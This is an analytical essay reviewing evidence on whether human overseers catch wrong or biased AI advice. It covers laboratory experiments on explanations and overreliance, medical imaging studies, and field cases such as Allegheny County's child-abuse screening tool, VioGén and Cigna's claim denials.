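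On small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the path as without it. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, the path reduced overreliance. Following a coloured line through a maze of that size is much faster than solving it alone. In further experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, such as a line instead of a list of directions like "left, up, right". It also fell when a right answer earned more money.

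Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. For the benefits officer, a rough version of their account says that a check is worth making when

p × d × b > c

where p is the chance that the flag is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal this, b the value to her of catching an error, and c the cost of checking. Suppose that catching a wrong flag is worth an hour of her time, one flag in ten is wrong, and looking at the mailing records would always settle the matter. The check is then worth up to six minutes. If she has to request the records from another department and it takes twenty, she will let the flag stand. If her screen links to them and it takes one, she will look. A feature attribution changes c very little, because it does not bring her any closer to the records. The inequality also implies that people will check less as systems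 improve, since p falls.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. A highlighted passage from a trusted encyclopaedia lets a reader verify where Einstein was born. Highlighting in a film review is much less help in verifying whether the reviewer liked the film, because a reviewer may praise the special effects and still hate it. The type of explanation therefore matters less than whether it lets a person verify the answer, which would explain why Haag found that no type worked best.

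The potential gain is large. Imagine a task with many possible answers and explanations that always let a person recognise a right one. She accepts those answers and works out the rest herself, so her accuracy is

a + (1 − a)s

where a is the model's accuracy and s is her own accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. With a = 0.80 and s = 0.60 the result is 0.92, well above either. Even a model that is right only 10% of the time would lift a person who is right 80% of the time to 82%.

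Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. All five results with checkable explanations showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three, people also achieved it with only advice and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld already knew the outcomes when they sorted the results, and the five checkable cases all involved mazes or questions with definite answers.

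One of Fok and Weld's classifications looks doubtful. They count the arguments in Bansal's logic questions as uncheckable, yet a reader can compare an argument with the question, and in the later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, written reasons raised accuracy on such questions by 24 percentage points. Bansal's arguments were at most two sentences long and their readers already had a confidence score, which may explain why the results differed. Still, if the same kind of explanation can count as checkable or not depending on how the experiment turned out, the thesis explains less than it seems to. Fok and Weld do make a testable prediction. If people must find the nearest of three exits, showing the path to one exit should not help them, but showing the shortest path to each should.

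The thesis fits the apartment experiments well, because the weights show how the model reached its price but not what the apartment is worth. The maze experiments show that the thesis is incomplete. Small mazes were just as checkable as large ones, yet the path made no difference in the small ones. For an explanation to help, checking must take much less effort than doing the task, and people have to look at the explanation.

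Laws tend to treat automated decisions based on existing facts and those based on predictions alike. An officer can look up today whether the city sent a reminder to the wrong address, but no explanation can verify a prediction about whether a borrower will repay, because the outcome is still in the future. A loan officer can check the inputs but has to take the forecast largely on trust.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. An explanation that misdescribed the score would still serve the officer well if it led her to the reminder letter. This conflicts with the European requirement to describe what the system "actually applied", but mostly because the two concern different readers. A claimant who wants to contest the score, or an auditor who wants to test it, needs a true account of how it works.

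### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick judgements and can make people less likely to skim explanations. One asks people for their own decision before they see the AI's, and another makes them wait for its advice. In a task about the nutritional content of meals, these features reduced overreliance on the AI more than showing an explanation alone did.

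People performed better with the designs they liked and trusted less, and people who enjoy effortful thinking got most of the benefit. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people less willing to follow the AI when it was right. When most outputs are right, a few extra mistaken overrides can outweigh the corrections, so a design can reduce overreliance and still lower accuracy.

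Other experiments give partial support. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every price before seeing the model, those who later saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than participants had in the earlier experiments. But Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people spent on their first decision, the less likely they were to change it, and people can become attached to wrong answers as easily as to right ones. Cau and Spano, whose loan task used no forcing features, found no significant difference in accuracy between people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't. This gives employers little reason to choose overseers by that trait.

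A simple forcing feature could hide the score until the benefits officer fills in a blank field on whether anything in the file explains the late report. This would take extra time on every file, including the many where the flag is right.

### Whether accuracy should settle the matter

Results like Haag's support the blunt policy argument that regulators should stop demanding explanations and demand proof of accuracy instead, if explanations barely change decisions and people with advice often do worse than the model alone. Fok and Weld give an extreme case in which a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time. When she is unsure, she should follow the model even though it will occasionally be wrong, and an explanation she cannot verify might only lead her to override it.

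Developers usually measure accuracy on test cases that resemble the training data, so the accuracy figure does not reveal a flaw common to both. Explanations showed that the newsgroup classifier described earlier scored 94% partly by reading message headers. Someone who cares only about outcomes still has a reason to want explanations, because they can reveal that a system will do worse in use than in testing. Fok and Weld think explanations may be better suited to debugging and auditing than to single decisions.

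Outcomes also include what happens after the decision. If an explanation prompts the claimant to point out the misdirected reminder, the city can correct his file and perhaps the rule. An experiment that ends when a participant clicks an answer does not measure these corrections. Haag's figures don't show how many errors claimants would correct, and the number could be small if few people appeal.

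So the argument from accuracy is strong against the common policy of showing overseers a feature attribution and treating it as a safeguard. It is much weaker against giving explanations to developers, auditors and the people the decision affects.

### Volunteers and real overseers

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* examined 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. Twenty used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The participants in Bansal's review tasks spent about 13 minutes on the experiment, earned $3.35 on average, and did not risk losing a home or a benefit payment if they were wrong.

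It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiment, so an officer who knows that a family's income depends on her decision may check more carefully than a volunteer. But she also has a queue of files, which leaves less time for each check. The models in these experiments were also wrong far more often than many organisations would accept, from 16% of the time on the reviews to 35% on the logic questions, and someone who sees only one error a month may stop checking.

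Medicine has more experiments with professionals, though many are small. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical images, and called the evidence "methodologically fragile". Heatmaps and other attributions improved clinicians' opinions of the AI more clearly than their decisions. Similar past cases and explanations in terms of medical concepts did better in several studies. That would fit the verifiability thesis, since a radiologist can compare a new scan with an old one that has a confirmed diagnosis.

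The experiments on reviews, apartments and mazes also put all the information participants could use on one screen. The people who priced apartments had no further records to check, whereas the officer's best chance of catching the wrong flag is to open the mailing records.

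## Experiments on whether supervisors catch wrong and biased advice

An overseer matters most when the system is wrong, but researchers rarely get to observe this when the system is good. Some therefore make part of the advice wrong or biased on purpose, mix it with good advice, and record how people respond to each. Because they know which advice is wrong, they can often measure the rates of both correct and mistaken overrides. These experiments come closer than any other kind to testing whether an overseer would step in.

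### Heatmaps that pointed to the fault

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. Participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. They assessed two cases alone and six with an AI model's predictions. In three of those six, the model was deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

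About half of the participants also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray influenced each prediction. When the model was biased, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The heatmap therefore pointed to the fault, at least to someone who knew that low bone density is not evidence of pneumonia.

Participants were 73.0% accurate without AI. The models changed their accuracy as follows, in percentage points.

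| AI model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, people who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than people who didn't (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is not a significant difference. Heatmaps might have restored more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased models, or slightly increased the loss, but they almost certainly did not restore all of it. These accuracies can't be converted into override rates, because a biased model may still be right about a particular patient.

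Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand what the heatmap means. When it shows a patch of colour over the ribs, the clinician has to notice that the patch covers bone, realise that bone density is a clue to age, and suspect that the model is using age as a shortcut. The benefits officer would have to reason in a similar way to work out from "recent change of address" that a reminder went to the wrong house.

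Heatmaps did better in an experiment with manipulated mammograms, where they cut automation bias among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. About one in five manipulated cases still led to a biased decision. Heatmaps may have helped more here because a radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge whether anything is there, whereas Jabbour's participants had to recognise that the model was using the wrong kind of evidence. The drop in automation bias is an improvement only if it isn't offset by a rise in mistaken overrides.

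Physicians who don't know where errors usually occur seem especially vulnerable to bad advice. In *Do as AI say*, physicians diagnosed eight chest X-ray cases with accurate or inaccurate advice. Their diagnoses were much more accurate with good advice than with bad advice in two cases where they had to know that disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs is easy to miss. A physician who knows this can check both places regardless of the advice.

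### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast images that guides the next step in care. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

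Figures in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), from the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal where the study appeared, show that the radiologists' screens could display a heatmap. But Dratsch and colleagues did not compare readers with and without heatmaps, so their experiment did not test the effect of explanations.

The published accuracies are enough to apply the override formula, with p = 0.30.

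| Radiologists | Wrong suggestions corrected | Right suggestions overridden (f) | Change from the AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 19.8% | 20.3% | −8.3 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 24.8% | 18.7% | −5.7 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 45.5% | 17.7% | +1.3 points |

A radiologist can reject a wrong category and choose another wrong one. The correct override rate may therefore be higher than the share of wrong categories that radiologists correct, and only the corrections raise accuracy.

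The inexperienced readers corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and replaced about a fifth of the right ones with wrong answers. The very experienced readers did much better, but their overrides improved on the system's accuracy only because it was wrong so often. If they corrected and introduced errors at the same rates, they would lower the accuracy of any system that is wrong less than 28% of the time. This estimate may be too harsh on them, since some disagreements about a BI-RADS category may make little difference to the patient. It is also based on only five very experienced readers.

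Every reading in this experiment came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 difficult mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings of brain scans with and without AI. Nine readers assessed 20 scans both ways, and on some of the scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI, but in only 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the inexperienced readers could evidently judge many of these scans correctly on their own and gave up their judgement when the AI disagreed.

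A system can also mislead people when it flags nothing. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues in which breast-screening readers coped well with false alarms but searched less thoroughly when the AI flagged nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, for cancers the AI had missed, the ten readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The usual explanation doesn't help in these cases because it explains a mark on the image, and there is no mark. The benefits officer is in an even worse position because she never sees the claims that the score leaves unflagged.

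### False explanations for sound advice

Experimenters can also plant the error in the explanation itself. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the facts that pushed each dose up or down. Eight clinicians set doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with the AI's dose, then with the dose and its explanation. An expert panel's doses served as the right answers.

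The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. Their confidence, on a ten-point scale, rose from 7.18 alone to 7.79 with the dose and 8.49 with the explanation as well.

For ten cases, He and colleagues then replaced the real explanations with false ones. They randomly shuffled the facts and their supposed effects, and experts checked that none of the false explanations described a rare but plausible situation. The clinicians still saw the AI's dose and did not know that the explanations were false. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, and junior clinicians were affected most.

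This experiment doesn't show how well people catch wrong advice, because it paired the false reasons with the system's ordinary doses. The benefit score also combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a doctor who sensibly grew suspicious of a nonsensical reason but kept the right dose could score lower. Even so, the result limits Fok and Weld's argument that faithfulness matters little for a single decision, because a false explanation can do harm if it gives an overseer a reason to change a sound output.

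### Warnings about error

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies partly on overseers being aware that they may follow a system too readily. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a simple warning helps. Participants decided whether patients had a fictitious disease by judging whether most cells in invented tissue samples were dark or light. A simulated AI gave recommendations for 60 samples. It was wrong on all ten samples with one particular 60:40 mix of cells and right on the other 50.

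In the first experiment, with 175 students, some participants were told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, others were told that 80% were correct, and a third group was given no figure. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. There were only two possible answers, so the published error rates convert directly into approximate override rates.

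| Experiment and message | h | f | Change from the AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 87% | 1.6% | +13.2 points |
| 1: "80% correct" | 80% | 1.2% | +12.3 points |
| 1: no figure | 71% | 1.0% | +11.0 points |
| 2: general warning | 83% | 1.5% | +12.6 points |
| 2: no warning | 71% | 1.2% | +10.8 points |
| 3: general warning | 68% | 1.2% | +10.3 points |
| 3: no warning | 65% | 0.8% | +10.2 points |

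In the first two experiments, the warnings led people to reject more of the wrong recommendations and hardly any more of the right ones. The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning, but the benefit almost vanished. Vicente and Matute also conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference between those two groups was not significant.

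In the third experiment, people without AI were about 96.8% accurate. People with AI were about 93.5% accurate, whether or not they had received the warning. They were ten percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, but would have done better without it. The override formula can't show this because it compares the overseer with the system, not with the same person working alone.

Some of the harm persisted after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had used it without a warning misjudged 24% of the samples it used to get wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. The warned group misjudged 15%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. This is a concern for any agency that wants to use its overseers' decisions to check the system or as data for the next version.

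Supervisors could be trained as well as warned, but there is little evidence on whether training helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial of flawed ChatGPT advice described earlier had no untrained group. The trial therefore shows that the physicians' AI course did not make them immune to wrong advice, but it can't show whether the course helped. The same review describes an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI, so a warning about machines may address only part of the problem.

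### Recommendations that discriminate

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, studied human resources and banking professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. Then 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

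Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The screen showed the AI's grade for each characteristic, which the researchers derived with LIME, so professionals with the generic AI could see that men gained marks for their gender and women lost them. The researchers also told these professionals that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

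The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They had favoured women when working alone. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI and reversed to favour men when they used the generic AI. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

The overseers did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Their European result still shows that advice can change who gets hired even when overseers ignore much of it. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment with a much stronger effect, in which people with a race-biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the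 time, while people without AI chose equally across groups.

The professionals followed the generic AI no less than the fair one. An effective warning should have made them follow it less, so the low figure is not evidence that the warning worked. The study can't isolate the effect of the displayed grades, because everyone with an AI saw them.

In this experiment, advice can also be wrong because it is biased, even when it correctly predicts performance. The generic hiring model predicted performance with 91% accuracy and the fair one with 85%, so a professional who overrode the generic AI to be fairer could expect to earn less. Under the override formula, that override would count as a mistake whenever the man the AI favoured was better at sums. An employer who must not discriminate needs a separate measure, such as the gap between the selection rates of equally qualified men and women.

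Follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest that the conflict also arises at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the system's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers this guidance and data on their own performance and possible biases.

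### Displays of bias in parole decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or deny parole, using profiles based on the COMPAS data. Each person made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, against which ethnic group, and how much each input contributed.

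The researchers measured bias as the gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates. This gap averaged 26.6 percentage points when people worked alone, 16.7 when they saw recommendations, and 11.1 when they also saw the chart. The gap between male and female candidates shrank in a similar way, although the chart was about ethnicity. Daish and colleagues describe the gain from adding the chart to the recommendations as marginal.

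The recommendations and the charts were simulated. Half of the recommendations were right and half wrong, in equal numbers for each group, and random numbers determined the bias in each chart. A chart therefore contained no information about whether the recommendation beside it was wrong. Because p is 0.50, the published figures are enough to work out the override rates:

h = 0.5 + accuracy − agreement with the AI

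f = 1.5 − accuracy − agreement with the AI

With recommendations alone, accuracy was 59.4% and agreement 58.9%, which implies that people overrode about 51% of wrong recommendations (h) and about 32% of right ones (f). With the charts, they overrode slightly more of both, about 53% and 34%, and were no better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones.

The reduction in bias has a more serious problem. The researchers ignored the direction of each participant's gap, so a chance gap favoring white candidates could not cancel one favoring Black candidates. Chance also produces bigger gaps over fewer decisions. Over four candidates from each group, a participant who treats both groups identically and is right 60% of the time would have an average gap of about 27 points by chance alone.

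| Condition | Candidates from each group | Average gap reported | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 27 points | 27 points |
| Recommendations | 8 | 17 points | 19 points |
| Recommendations and chart | 16 | 11 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not distort the results. But the calculation in the table, which treats each decision as independent, suggests that this difference could account for the whole decline. The charts may still have helped, but confirming that would require an experiment with equal numbers of decisions.

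Participants also rated the version with charts as harder to use, and they correctly identified the amount of the AI's bias only 65% of the time and its direction only 60% of the time. Given these results and those of the European study, there is little good evidence that telling people about a system's bias makes their decisions fairer.

### What helps people catch an error

People can know roughly how often a system is wrong without recognizing which outputs are wrong. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the students who received no error rate later guessed that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, yet they had followed 29% of its wrong recommendations. A message about the sample in front of them, such as "the AI often fails when the two colours are nearly equal", would have been more useful. For the city, it might be a notice on the file that the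 claimant moved shortly before the reminder went out.

Such a signal is useful only to someone who knows what it means. Jabbour's heatmaps highlighted bone in the case at hand, but clinicians generally didn't infer from this that the model was relying on the patient's age. The experienced aneurysm readers needed no signal, presumably because they could recognise a harmless variation in a blood vessel. A benefits office can't wait fifteen years for its staff to learn which flags tend to be wrong, but it can tell them about the faults it has already found. If a design record listed those faults, staff could use it directly in individual cases, though none of these experiments tested one.

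An independent first judgement gives the overseer something to compare with the output. The third tissue experiment allows a rough estimate of how much this might help. People without AI correctly classified 96% of the samples that the AI got wrong, while people who could see its recommendations rejected only 65% to 68% of the wrong ones. If the second group had recorded their own answers first, those answers would have contradicted nearly all of the AI's errors and only about 3% of its correct recommendations.

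That estimate assumes either that people would stand by their first answer or that a disagreement would send the case to a second person. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians form a view before they consult the system, but presents the benefit as a hypothesis. The tissue task was also easy. An officer who judges a claim from the same incomplete file used to calculate the score may reach the same wrong answer on her own, and her agreement would then make the flag look more reliable than it is.

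### What planted errors cannot show

Wrong advice was common in these experiments, from 17% of recommendations in the tissue task to 50% in the parole task. If one in every 1,000 flags from the city's score were wrong and the officer reviewed 50 flags a day, she would see a wrong one about once every four working weeks. Researchers would need 100,000 reviews to watch overseers handle 100 such errors, so they plant errors instead.

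The same override rates have different consequences when errors are rare. The students who knew that 20% of recommendations were wrong had the best results in the tissue task, with h = 87% and f = 1.6%. At one error in 1,000, those rates would lower accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, because mistaken overrides would far outnumber corrections. Overseers who rarely meet an error may all but stop overriding, which would leave good decisions alone but let the rare bad one through. A session of an hour or less can't show how far overriding would decline.

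Researchers also have to plant errors that have a known right answer, which favours faults somebody has already thought of, such as a model that gives too much weight to age. The city's analysts did not think of the misdirected reminder, so they would not have planted it in a test. A high rate of correct overrides for known faults is evidence only that supervisors catch those faults.

Finally, the participants could easily reject the advice, without having to write a justification, delay the next case or explain themselves to a manager.

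## What supervisors do in working systems

In working systems, an overseer may need a supervisor's permission to reject a system's advice, and the decision affects real people. One of the most closely studied examples is the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports a concern about a child, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from county records of the family's dealings with child welfare, the courts, jail and other services. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as support for professional judgment, not a replacement for it.

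The county made it harder for screeners to overrule a high risk score than a low one. When the estimated risk of foster care falls in the highest range (18 or above), the software marks the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating. A screener who wants to investigate a low-scoring family doesn't need approval.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

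A fault discovered some time after the launch had distorted some of the scores. Database queries had returned zeros instead of the actual values in families' records. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The county disclosed the fault and still had the scores its screeners had seen, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could compare them with the scores the screeners should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports, from before and after the launch, in which the screener had a real choice.

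Screeners used the tool. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%.

They still overrode the software in about a third of the cases it labelled mandatory, even though every override needed approval. They investigated 66% of all cases with that label and 57% of those that got it only because of the fault.

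These figures allow a rough estimate of both override rates. Screeners investigated about 71% of the cases that deserved the label, with little difference by the score they saw. They therefore overrode about 43% of the wrong labels (h) and 29% of the right ones (f). By the formula from the first section, overrides at these rates bring decisions closer to the correct labels only if more than 40% of the labels are wrong. But that standard is too strict here, because even a correctly calculated label only predicts foster care. A screener can believe the prediction and still see no reason to investigate, for example because somebody visited the family last month.

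The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underscored families they investigated later received services, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low, screeners were as likely to investigate as when the mandatory label appeared.

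None of this proves that anyone noticed a wrong score. Families with long histories may also prompt more alarming calls, so a screener who listened to the caller and ignored the score could produce the same pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which suggests they didn't detect it. The screeners seem to have corrected many individual cases without finding the cause.

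### Catching errors without an explanation

The tool gave screeners a score without explaining it. But they had the caller's account and direct access to the county's records, which contained the correct history even when the score did not reflect it. Many screeners had learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records.

An explanation might have helped or harmed. A display reading "previous reports: 0" beside a file containing five would have exposed the fault quickly. But De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have trusted such a summary, stopped opening the records, and so missed more of the families whose scores were too low.

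Staff who joined after 2016 have always worked with the score, and they may not do as well as longer-serving staff. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined whether experience affected how workers coped with the faulty scores, and reports that senior screeners consistently send more reports for investigation, so experience at least changes how people decide.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed the county's workers and watched them use the tool. The workers had little formal information about how it reached its scores, and they built their own theories by watching scores across cases. How far they relied on it depended on what information they had about a family that the model lacked, what they believed the model did well, and pressure from the organisation. They also knew that the tool estimates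 whether a court will remove the child within two years, whereas a screener has to judge whether the child is safe now. A worker who understands this distinction can apply it in every case without an explanation of any individual score.

Access to records is of little use to people who have no time to read them. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) reports on interviews at a different child-welfare agency, where 16 of 20 participants said high caseloads and other constraints kept them from using algorithms as intended.

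### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Overrides can also change how a system treats different groups. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated in 2022 that Allegheny's workers had reduced the gap between Black and white children to 9 percentage points, from the 20 that the tool would have produced on its own. The county then told them about errors in their data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with a corrected dataset in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

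| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held up, but it compares the workers with a hypothetical system that nobody has run. Under that system, every child in the tool's high-risk band would be investigated, which would mean more investigations overall than the workers carried out. The gap hardly changed from what it was under the workers' decisions before 2016.

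One reason for the difference may be that workers discounted old information. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary on the GroupLens research group's blog, quotes a worker who saw no connection between a prison term ten years earlier and a family's present situation.

The correction reversed another result. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is better. They add that the tool's own target is a poor test of workers, who are aiming at something else.

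*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares practice before and after the launch, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Reports involving Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and this gap shrank by 3.3 points. Most of the change came from reports with the highest scores, where the software makes investigation the default, which suggests that the default caused at least part of it. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool, so they have a stake in the findings.

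The two findings are compatible because workers with the tool may treat Black and white families more alike than the tool alone would, and more alike than they did without it.

### Systems that staff rarely overrode

Many supervisors rarely disagree with their system. Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again, and the rating determines how much protection she gets. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's rating in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise a rating but not lower it.

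The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review had examined 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The software had rated the risk of further abuse as negligible or low for 55 of them. An officer could have raised any of those ratings. The figures do not give an error rate, because a review of killings leaves out women with low ratings who were not attacked again.

In 2014 Polish employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change a profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in 100. They had little time to consider the result, feared trouble with their superiors, and tended to regard the computer as objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis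 for the profiling.

Cigna, an American health insurer, used software that checked whether a test was on the company's list of accepted tests for a patient's diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor signed the denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors could sign denials in batches without opening a patient's file. Cigna said the process covered simple, inexpensive tests and sped up payment to doctors.

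At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of work. A doctor who spent five minutes on each file could review 1,200 in that time. An explanation of the mismatch could not have made the signature a check on the decision, because 1.2 seconds is too short to read one.

Formal obstacles do not explain these differences. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label and still overrode about a third of them, while Polish clerks could change a profile themselves but almost never did. The screeners could compare the score with a phone call and a set of records. The Polish clerks had less time and more reason to fear the consequences of making a change.

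### Judges and recruiters who went their own way

Frequent overrides are not necessarily a good sign either. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Release without money bail became the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases. Even that effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. More of the released defendants also missed court dates or committed new crimes.

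De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a separate analysis in which Alex Albright found that the racial gap in detention grew after the reform. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

An overseer's freedom to disagree helps only if she has good reasons for disagreeing. Like Allegheny's screeners, these judges had experience, authority and information of their own. But they also had a reason to err towards detention, because the public may blame a judge for a crime committed by someone she released, but seldom hears about a person she detained unnecessarily.

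Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to have made their software's choices more equal between women and men. Since 2023, the software has given them a list of 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy. They can use or skip the list before searching the CV database themselves. Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed the logs of 58,765 vacancies over 27 months in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. They divided a woman's chance of being selected from the database by a man's, so 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.70 for the software's top recommendations, 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list, and 0.85 when they used it and then searched for more candidates.

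Recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore come from the jobs rather than the software. It is safer to compare candidates only within the vacancies where recruiters used the list. In those vacancies, the top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 and the candidates whom recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79, which supports the claim that recruiters partly corrected the imbalance.

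It does not prove that they chose more fairly, because the ratio does not account for qualifications. A month with many vacancies for plumbers would lower the ratio even if every recruiter were impartial. Kaya and Bogers also had to infer many candidates' gender from first names, although the trends held among candidates who had stated their gender. Jobindex does not know whom employers hired. Kaya also works for the company. The mechanism is unclear because Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters.

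### Who uses explanations at work

In most organisations that used explanation methods in 2020, the main audience was engineers debugging their own models, rather than overseers. Umang Bhatt and colleagues found this when they interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They also found that few explanations reached the people whom the models affected. Engineers' use of explanations for debugging fits the laboratory evidence, in which explanations helped people find faults in a model more than they helped them judge single cases.

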